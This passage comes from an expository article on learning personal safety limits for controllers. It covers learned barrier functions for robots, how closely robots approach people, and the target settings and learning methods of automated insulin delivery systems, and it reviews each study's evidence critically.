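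If the machine stays the same, this dependence is an advantage, because a safety filter needs to know which states still leave a way out. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use the idea to train a control barrier function:

1. The software compares the states that the expert visits with those that its own controller visits, and learns to classify states that only its controller visits as unsafe.
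2. It simulates new trajectories and labels their states with this classifier.
3. It trains a neural network on the labels to serve as the barrier function.

The next table compares these filters with ones trained on correct labels.

| Simulated task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, correct labels | Goal reached, learned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot passing an obstacle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% |
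| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Car passing an obstacle | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Quadrotor staying off the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% |

The method did well on the first three tasks, but the quadrotor crashed in one run out of six, which is not safe by any ordinary standard. Some of these crashes were due to a shortcut that saved training time, and without it the collision rate fell to 9.3%. Two earlier methods crashed in at least 65% of runs. A barrier function normally comes with a proof of safety, but Yang and Sibai acknowledge that a network trained on examples loses that guarantee.

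The method also needs a model of the machine and a controller that can already do the task when safety doesn't matter. The method tends to treat places the expert never visited as unsafe, which is a sensible default but can rule out useful behaviour. The experts were computer programs, which supplied 60 recordings for the quadrotor and 150 for the simplest robot. Providing that many would be far more work for a person than pressing a key 16 times.

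Choosing the demonstrations carefully could reduce that work. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) model the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process and use its uncertainty to choose where the next demonstration should start and end. This recovered constraints more accurately than choosing those points at random, both in simulation and on hardware. It could also help with the drone's problem, because the software would request a demonstration near the lower edge of the gate instead of waiting for a task to take the drone there.

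### A comfortable user in danger

Corrections and demonstrations reveal what a person accepts, which may differ from what is physically safe. *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of four-legged robots, notes that people may feel unsafe when there is no physical risk, because familiarity, predictability and a sense of control affect how safe they feel. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) also lists confidence and control among the factors. The same factors can make someone feel safe near a real hazard.

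A woman who has used an assistive robot arm for years may be happy for it to pass 5 centimetres from her face at 0.6 m/s, because it has never touched her. Whenever it keeps further away, she waves it closer. Her corrections are consistent, honest and early enough by her own standard, so Safe MPC Alignment can learn her limit as the theory predicts. But if the arm can brake at 1.5 m/s², it needs 12 centimetres to stop, so it will hit her if she leans forward at the wrong moment.

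Xie and colleagues define safety as what the user intends, so the learned constraint counts as correct under their method. More feedback from the user would only increase the software's confidence in the dangerous limit.

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to combine both kinds of safety in one score, which for an approaching robot is

score = [(d − v²/(2A) − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ,

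limited to values between 0 and 1. Here d is the distance in metres, v the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, and A the robot's strongest braking. The number ρ is personal, and a smaller ρ gives a higher score at the same distance.

Suppose a robot approaches at 0.75 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.28 metres to stop. At a distance of 1 metre, the score is 0.08 if ρ is 1 and 0.48 if ρ is 0.29, even though the robot's stopping distance is the same. If a controller has to keep the score above 0.4, the robot will stay 2.04 metres away from a person whose ρ is 1 but come within 0.88 metres of a person whose ρ is 0.29.

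A designer can prevent this by requiring only that the controller keep the score above zero. The score reaches zero at 0.74 metres whatever ρ is, because zero to any positive power is zero, so the controller keeps the same minimum distance from everyone.

Pandey and colleagues estimated ρ for 61 people, mostly students, in a simulated medical evacuation. It averaged 0.29 for people waiting for the robot to carry them and 0.97 for bystanders. The researchers interpret the lower figure as greater tolerance of closeness. But the people the robot carried rated their general safety at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for bystanders. Their ratings of the robot's approach also rose from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5 between the first and second trials, while the fitted score fell from 0.88 to 0.83. It is therefore doubtful that a low ρ shows someone feels comfortable, and it provides no evidence that they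 are safe. The researchers calculated ρ afterwards, so it never changed how the robot moved.

How software collects feedback also affects what it can learn about safety. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates beside robots in virtual reality. The software asked 21 of them at regular intervals whether the robot had kept enough distance, and the other 23 could give feedback whenever they liked. Of the prompted answers, 93% were positive, compared with 78% of the spontaneous ones. Spontaneous feedback matched people's later answers to safety questionnaires much better, and workload did not clearly differ between the two groups.

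This supports letting users interrupt, as Safe MPC Alignment does, if the aim is to learn how they feel. There was only weak evidence that spontaneous feedback also tracked physical danger better. Coroiu and colleagues measured danger by how soon the robot would have hit the person, and their estimate of the difference was compatible with zero. They also excluded four people who gave no feedback, and a robot that learns only from interruptions would have learned nothing from them.

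### Letting users tighten a limit but not loosen it

In that experiment, the robots always stopped when they came within 1 metre of anyone, whatever the participants said. A similar fixed limit could protect the woman with the robot arm. The controller would enforce two constraints at once:

g_fixed(ξ) ≤ 0 and g_user(ξ) ≤ 0.

The controller must satisfy both a fixed constraint that engineers set on physical grounds and a second constraint that the user teaches. Because both apply, the user's constraint can only add restrictions. The safety guarantee holds even if corrections are wrong or late, or confidence is misplaced, provided that the fixed constraint is right and the controller can find a plan that satisfies it.

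The serving robot has only one weight, so engineers can get the same effect by starting the range at 0.3 metres instead of 0. If a diner keeps beckoning the robot closer, the guesses will move towards 0.3, and the software can report that she wants something outside the permitted range. Engineers can then explain the limit to her or review it. The drone would need a separate fixed constraint because its 20 weights don't correspond to distances as simply.

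In Pandey and colleagues' model, the rule would allow only ρ values of 1 or more. With the threshold of 0.4, the most cautious bystander, whose ρ was 2.87, would get 3.1 metres instead of 2.04. Most of the people waiting for the robot would get no adjustment, since their average ρ was far below 1.

Taken literally, the rule could give new users a robot that comes as close as the engineers allow, if the fixed limit is the starting point and users can only tighten it. A cautious default avoids this problem. The serving robot could start at 1 metre and let each diner adjust the distance in either direction, down to a minimum of 0.3 metres.

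A tighter limit is not always safer. A car that keeps extra distance from parked cars moves closer to oncoming traffic, and a robot arm that slows down near its user may hold a hot pan over her lap for longer. Users should be allowed to tighten a limit only if engineers have checked that this doesn't create another hazard.

Tight limits can also leave the controller with no plan that satisfies them, just as a strict personal braking limit can. With a learned minimum distance of 1.25 metres, a robot 50 cm wide can't pass a diner in an aisle 1.5 metres wide. It could wait or ask her permission to come closer.

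As with fixed traffic rules, a user who finds the fixed limit too strict may switch the machine off. But a limit based on physics can vary with the machine's speed. At 0.2 m/s, the assistive arm needs only 1.3 centimetres to stop, so engineers could give the woman the closeness she wants by letting the arm pass 5 centimetres from her face if it slowed down first.

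## Automated insulin delivery: personal settings where errors can kill

An insulin pump can't take back a dose the way a robot arm can back away when it comes too close. Insulin under the skin keeps lowering blood glucose for hours, and the pump can only stop adding more. Even so, companies sell pumps with settings that users can adjust, and records from more than 100,000 people show how those settings relate to glucose levels.

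### A loop that can only push one way

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. *Review of automated insulin delivery systems for individuals with type 1 diabetes* (Aiello, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) describes the three main parts of a system that replaces the missing insulin: a glucose sensor, an algorithm and a pump. The algorithm typically reads the sensor every five minutes and calculates the next small dose. In many systems, users still have to request a larger dose, called a bolus, when they eat.

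Too little insulin lets glucose rise. Within hours this can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can be fatal, and over years high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which is usually the more immediate danger. Insulet's *Omnipod® 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) warns that hypoglycaemia can lead to seizure, loss of consciousness and death. Sugar corrects a mild low, but someone who is asleep or unconscious can't eat it. The same warnings cover a sensor that reads too high, since the algorithm then gives too much insulin.

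Clinicians judge these systems mainly by time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. According to Aiello and colleagues, the usual goals are more than 70% in range and less than 4% below 70 mg/dL. In pregnancy the range is 63 to 140 mg/dL, and for some older people with other illnesses, more than 50% of the day between 70 and 180 mg/dL is enough.

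### What users may change

The table compares two widely used systems, Insulet's Omnipod 5 and the MiniMed 780G. The limits for the 780G come from MiniMed's *Entering recommended SmartGuard™ settings* and its guide to temporary targets, and from Medtronic's *SmartGuard™ technology*.

| Setting | Omnipod 5 | MiniMed 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose target | 100 to 150 mg/dL in steps of 10, with up to eight periods a day | 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL |
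| Temporary target, for exercise | 150 mg/dL for 1 to 24 hours, with less automatic insulin | 150 mg/dL for 30 minutes to 24 hours, with no automatic corrections |
| How long insulin acts | 2 to 6 hours, but this affects only boluses | Also affects automatic corrections; 2 hours recommended |
| Grams of carbohydrate per unit of insulin | Affects meal boluses | Affects meal boluses |
| Background rate for manual use | Normally no effect in automatic mode | No effect in automatic mode |

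The setting in the third row, the insulin's assumed duration, could surprise someone who changes brands. Shortening it doesn't change the automatic doses on the Omnipod, but on the MiniMed 780G it is a "lever to strengthen auto corrections".

The user can't change other parts of the Omnipod's algorithm. It predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead, and it always pauses insulin if the last reading was below 60 mg/dL. She can't directly change the ceiling on automatic doses either. The system calculates this ceiling and a baseline rate from her recent total daily insulin, and updates both when she replaces the pump, at least every three days.

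She can influence these locked numbers indirectly, because her daily total includes the boluses she requests. Suppose she eats 200 grams of carbohydrate a day and changes her ratio from 10 grams per unit to 8. Her meal boluses rise from 20 units a day to 25. If her other insulin stays at 20 units, her total rises from 40 to 45, and the next pump calculates its starting baseline from the higher figure. The automatic doses may shrink to compensate, but the lock evidently doesn't completely isolate the locked settings from the ones she can change.

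MiniMed (2026) warns against using the automatic mode for people who need less than 8 or more than 250 units of insulin a day. Insulet tells users to consult their healthcare provider before changing the target, but the system does not enforce this.

### Lower targets, more time in range, slightly more lows

In Insulet's main trial, 240 people aged 6 to 70 used the Omnipod 5 for three months and chose their own glucose targets. The time below 70 mg/dL is a median. Too few adults chose targets of 140 or 150 mg/dL to give useful results.

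| Target (mg/dL) | Children 6–13: in range | Children: below 70 | Ages 14–70: in range | Ages 14–70: below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 68.4% | 1.51% | 75.6% | 0.99% |
| 120 | 67.5% | 1.16% | 73.4% | 0.91% |
| 130 | 64.2% | 0.71% | 63.6% | 0.26% |
| 140 | 59.2% | 0.59% | – | – |
| 150 | 53.3% | 0.12% | – | – |

Both columns fall as the target rises, as expected when the controller gives less insulin. But a user's actual glucose level will differ from the target. Children with a target of 110 averaged 159, because meals raise glucose faster than insulin lowers it. Those with a target of 150 averaged 184, so a target 40 higher went with an average only 25 higher.

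Since participants chose their targets, the table doesn't show what would happen if a given child switched to a different one. Families may pick a high target because their child tends to go low. If so, the table understates how well a higher target protects against lows. The data at the extremes are also sparse, with 73 days at a target of 150 in children, compared with 6,289 at 110.

An earlier trial avoided part of this problem by having all 36 participants spend three days at each of three glucose targets: 130, 140 and 150. Among those aged 14 and over, time in range was 75.1% at 130, 67.6% at 140 and 63.7% at 150. Among children, it was highest at 140. Three days is a short test, and everyone started at 130, so early difficulties with a new machine could have affected the results at that target. Afterwards, participants could choose their own targets, and average overnight glucose was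 lowest at 110, according to *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*.

Larger datasets from the 780G show a similar trade-off. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* cites an analysis by Arrieta and colleagues that included 3,211 users under 15. With insulin duration set to 2 hours, users with a target of 100 mg/dL spent 78.9% of the time in range and 3.6% below it, compared with 76.5% and 2.7% for those with a target of 110 mg/dL. Users with the lower target therefore spent about 35 more minutes in range each day and 13 more minutes below it. In another analysis, of 101,629 users, time in range averaged 76.2% with the recommended settings and 69.9% without. These comparisons are also between different people.

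*The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports the same pattern among more than 20,000 users of a third system, Control-IQ. Stronger settings were associated with more time in range and, to a lesser degree, more time below it.

A user can see her time in range on her phone, but not her risk of a severe low, one in which she needs someone else's help. The main Omnipod trial recorded three severe lows among 240 people over three months, or about one per person every 20 years. Insulet attributes none of them to the automatic dosing. If a more aggressive setting doubled the risk to one every 10 years, she could be satisfied with it for a long time before finding out.

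### Drawing a score under old glucose traces

A target is a crude way to express a preference, and users have to work out which target produces the result they want. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) proposes that patients instead mark the parts of their own records that they like. Its method, PAINT, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy (a rule that assigns a dose to each situation) by maximising a total score. PAINT learns offline, meaning from recordings, so it doesn't try half-trained policies on patients.

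PAINT works in four steps:

1. The patient looks at past glucose readings, meals and doses, and draws a line underneath. The line is high where she likes what happened and low where she doesn't, on a scale from −1 to +1.
2. A neural network learns to predict the height of her line from the situation and the dose. It then scores the rest of her records, which she hasn't marked.
3. Separately, the software trains a reference policy to keep a standard measure of glucose risk low.
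4. It tunes this policy towards her scores, with a penalty for departing from the reference.

The last step maximises the average, over recorded situations s, of

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π_ref(s))².

Here π(s) is the new policy's dose, π_ref(s) is the reference dose, and Q estimates the total future score after a dose. The patient sets λ with a slider. A larger λ gives her drawing more influence and the reference policy less.

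Emerson and colleagues used about six months of simulated records per patient, of which about three weeks had labels. Two days of labels were enough to improve on the untuned controller for each of three common goals. Labels with only two values, good and bad, also worked. Formulas supplied all the labels in the study, so nobody has timed how long a patient would take to mark two days of records, though it could take only a few minutes.

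### Where the 15% comes from

The researchers compared PAINT with a PID controller, a common type in commercial pumps, which bases the dose on the present glucose error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They measured risk with the Magni function, which is zero at about 139 mg/dL and rises much faster below that level than above it. A reading of 70 scores 25, and glucose has to reach 280 to score the same on the high side. In the first test, the simulated patient asked for a particular average level:

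| Target (mg/dL) | Risk with PID | Risk with PAINT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34,490 | 33,420 | −3% |
| 120 | 28,430 | 22,800 | −20% |
| 140 | 23,320 | 17,560 | −25% |
| None | 20,730 | 20,680 | 0% |
| 160 | 18,100 | 18,750 | +4% |
| 180 | 25,220 | 22,854 | −9% |
| 200 | 35,940 | 34,190 | −5% |

PAINT came within 5 mg/dL of the PID controller's level at every target. It did worse at 160 mg/dL, where the PID controller's risk was lowest and left the least room for improvement. The average risk in this table is 9% lower with PAINT, while the paper's abstract reports 15%.

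The 15% seems to come from a second test with three broader goals. PAINT's risk was 30% lower than PID's when the goal was more time in range, 0.4% higher when the goal was less time below range, and 15% lower when the goal was steadier glucose. On average, the risk was about 15% lower.

The first of them depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison. They chose the PID target that gave the most time in range while keeping risk under 35,000. The risk at that target was 34,489, almost the same as the table's result for a target of 100. A clinician who cared about both time in range and risk would probably have picked a higher target, and PAINT's advantage would have been smaller.

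### Testing the safety claim

The constraint that Emerson and colleagues say prevents preferences from leading to dangerous behaviour is a penalty, and it has the same weakness as the finite penalty on crossing a stop line. Suppose the reference dose is 1 unit an hour and the estimated score rises by 1 for each extra unit an hour. The formula then gives a dose of 1 + λ/2 units an hour, which is 1.2 units when λ is 0.4 and 3 units when λ is 4. It sets no limit on how far the dose can move from the reference.

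The penalty is also the same for half a unit of insulin too much as for half a unit too little, whether glucose is 250 or 75. But extra insulin at 75 could put the patient in hospital.

In the paper's results, the penalty didn't keep risk close to the reference. The row without a target, which appears to describe the untuned policy, has a risk of 20,680. Compared with that, risk was 62% higher with a target of 100 and 65% higher with a target of 200. Some of this increase was unavoidable because the simulated patient asked for unhealthy levels. But a label that rewarded lower doses, intended to prevent low blood glucose, also raised risk by 38%.

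The reference policy, which Emerson and colleagues call "verifiably safe", is a neural network that learned from the PID controller's records. Training it on a risk score doesn't verify that it is safe, because a good average can hide a rare, harmful dose. The policy also didn't minimise that score, since tuning it to a target of 140 reduced its risk by another 15%.

PAINT still did well when the researchers reversed 80% of the labels, so that good became bad. A network that fits such a mixture by least squares learns roughly the average label, which in this case is −0.6 times what the patient meant. The software is then optimising for the opposite of her wishes, so if the results hardly change, her drawing can't have had much influence on them. Emerson and colleagues offer a similar explanation: offline learning tends to stay close to the recorded behaviour, and these three goals already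 matched what the PID controller was doing. This protects a patient who makes mistakes, but it may frustrate one who wants something unusual.

Two further experiments show how a sensible request can go wrong. In the first, the labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, but the policy gave the extra insulin after meals instead of before. The researchers suspect that the recorded doses varied too little before meals for the software to learn from them.

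The second experiment dealt with compression lows, which are false low readings that occur when someone lies on the sensor. A controller that treats them as real cuts insulin unnecessarily. The labels rewarded higher doses whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. Trained on these labels, the policy cut insulin less, and glucose became slightly steadier. But glucose can really fall that fast, for example during exercise, and the same labels would then reward giving more insulin during the fall. A patient can mark a compression low in her records because she knows she was asleep on her sensor, but that information is not in the numbers the network receives.

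These results all come from three virtual patients, an adult, an adolescent and a child, in the UVA/Padova simulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal tests, but not for human trials. The researchers also changed λ between experiments. A bad value harms no one in a simulator, but a real patient would have to find the right slider position by trying it on herself.

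A hard limit on insulin would make these trials less dangerous. In *Dynamic Target Zone Modulation for Physical Activity Management in Artificial Pancreas*, Licini, Trevisan and colleagues (2026) penalise predicted lows more heavily than highs and cap the insulin still active in the body. A designer could place a similar cap between PAINT's policy and the pump, as a safety filter. The cap would hold for any drawing and any slider position, but it would need a good estimate of how long insulin acts in that patient.

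### Adapting without asking anything

*Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri, 2026) describes software that adjusts two settings of a model predictive controller once a day without involving the user. The first, β, scales the steady background dose. The second, α, determines how cautiously the controller adds insulin while earlier doses are still working.

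Each day, the software calculates a risk score from the sensor readings:

J = (low-glucose index) + r·(high-glucose index) + (penalty for emergency sugar).

The software also nudges both settings up or down on a fixed schedule. It compares recent days, giving more weight to those with settings close to the current ones, to estimate which direction lowers J, then takes a small step that way. If a step would take the settings outside the permitted region, the software uses the nearest permitted point instead. Unlike PAINT's penalty, this is a hard limit on the settings, and its usefulness depends on how well engineers choose the region.

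The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated adults whose meals and response to insulin varied from day to day. The table compares the method with no adaptation.

| Week | In range, fixed settings | In range, adapted | Below 70, fixed settings | Below 70, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.6% | 69.6% | 1.47% | 1.52% |
| 8 | 67.5% | 70.5% | 1.51% | 1.47% |
| 17 | 67.5% | 71.2% | 1.44% | 1.45% |

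Time in range rose by about 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, with almost no change in lows. By week 17, the average simulated adult spent 52 more minutes a day in range without answering any questions. The differences between individuals also grew slightly, so some may have improved little or got worse despite the higher average.

The method places a different demand on the user, who has to accept small experimental changes to her background insulin dose indefinitely. If β is close to 1, the daily nudge of 0.1 changes that dose by about 10%. Kashani and colleagues proved that if the effect of the starting point on her glucose response fades quickly enough and the risk has a single minimum, the settings settle near the best ones and the system stays stable. As with the thermostat that learned from yes-or-no answers, stability doesn't guarantee that a safety limit holds, so her glucose could still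 fall below 70.

Personalising a controller's model of the patient's body may matter more than personalising its objective. *Comparing individualization strategies of Model Predictive Control for Artificial Pancreas* (Cester, Prendin and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulator to compare three versions of a controller: one with a personal cost function (the objective), one with a personal model of glucose and insulin, and one with both. The two versions with a personal model did significantly better than the version with only a personal cost function, provided that the model was consistent with basic physiology. A model fitted to messy data could predict that insulin raises glucose, and a controller that relied on it would be dangerous.

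Dalla Man and Cobelli's earlier study, *MPC based Artificial Pancreas* (2012), had a similar result. In 100 simulated patients, a controller with a personal model performed better than one with only a tuned cost. But the controller with the personal model also had a differently tuned cost, so the model may not account for all of the improvement. Cester and colleagues addressed this by testing a version with only a personal model.

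These studies judge controllers by glucose control. That is the right measure for a model, but it is less suitable for a personal objective, which may be meant to give the user something other than the best average.

### What glucose readings can't reveal

Kashani and colleagues' results include an example of such a choice. They also tested an existing method that scales all insulin doses together. After 17 weeks, it had reduced time below range from 1.44% to 0.99% but left time in range unchanged at about 67.6%. Their own method gives a user 51 more minutes in range each day than the existing one, but also nearly 7 more minutes below range. Someone who lives alone and no longer feels the symptoms of low glucose might prefer the existing method, while someone who already has eye damage from high glucose might prefer the new one.

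The software can't work out this preference from the readings, because it is a choice about how to weigh low readings against high ones. The researchers set r, the weight on the high-glucose index in the risk score, to 1/3 for everyone. Suppose one setting gives a low-glucose index of 1 and a high-glucose index of 6, and another gives 2 and 3.6. With r at 1/3, the scores are 3.0 and 3.2, so the software picks the first setting. With r at 1/2, they are 4.0 and 3.8, so it picks the second. More data would make the indices more accurate but wouldn't show which r is right for this user.

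A clinician could estimate r with little effort from the patient by showing her a few pairs of daily glucose traces and asking which day she would rather have. The daily method could then take over, with r kept inside a range that doctors consider safe. None of these studies tried this combination.

Months of past readings also can't reveal a user's plans. MiniMed advises users to set the temporary target one to two hours before exercise, before sensor readings show any sign of it. Licini and colleagues' controller raises its target zone before, during and after exercise that the user has announced. In ten virtual adults, this reduced the number and length of exercise-related lows compared with the same controller without the change. The user can announce a run with one button press, but has to remember to do it.

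### When a new setting needs a regulator

Regulators clear a device together with the range of settings it offers and the rules by which it adapts, rather than approving each user's settings. An Omnipod user can therefore lower her glucose target from 120 to 110 mg/dL, and her next pump can start with a new baseline rate, without further FDA clearance.

Extending the Omnipod's range of targets, by contrast, involved a new FDA clearance. Until recently, its lowest target was 110 mg/dL, while the 780G already offered 100 and, according to the industry newsletter Close Concerns, a system called twiist went down to 87. *Insulet's Updated Omnipod 5 Algorithm Approved by FDA* (Fallabel, 2025) reports that a lower target was one of the two changes users had requested most over three years. Patient Care Online's *FDA clears Omnipod 5 algorithm updates adding 100 mg/dL target glucose option* describes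 the 510(k) clearance, which covered the extra target and other changes to the algorithm. A 510(k) is the FDA's route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance came in December 2025, and Fierce Biotech's *Insulet debuts latest enhancement to its popular Omnipod insulin delivery system* dates the launch to June 2026.

The evidence for the new 100 mg/dL target came from a simulation. Insulet's guide compares simulated users at that target with real users at 110 mg/dL. The simulated users spent 65.9% of the time in range and 1.8% below 70 mg/dL, against 63.4% and 1.5% for the real users. Insulet concludes that the lower target is no less safe. But simulated users forget a bolus or misjudge a meal only if the simulator is programmed to include such errors, so part of the difference may come from the simulator. Simulating both targets would have given a cleaner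 comparison. The change was small, though, and the company had years of human data on the other target settings.

PAINT would be much harder to clear in this way. A target is one number with six permitted values, so a company can test all six. PAINT changes thousands of network weights, and every drawing produces a different policy. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new submission. A plan for PAINT would need a test that each new policy must pass before it reaches the pump, and a limit on insulin that holds even if an unsafe policy passes the test.
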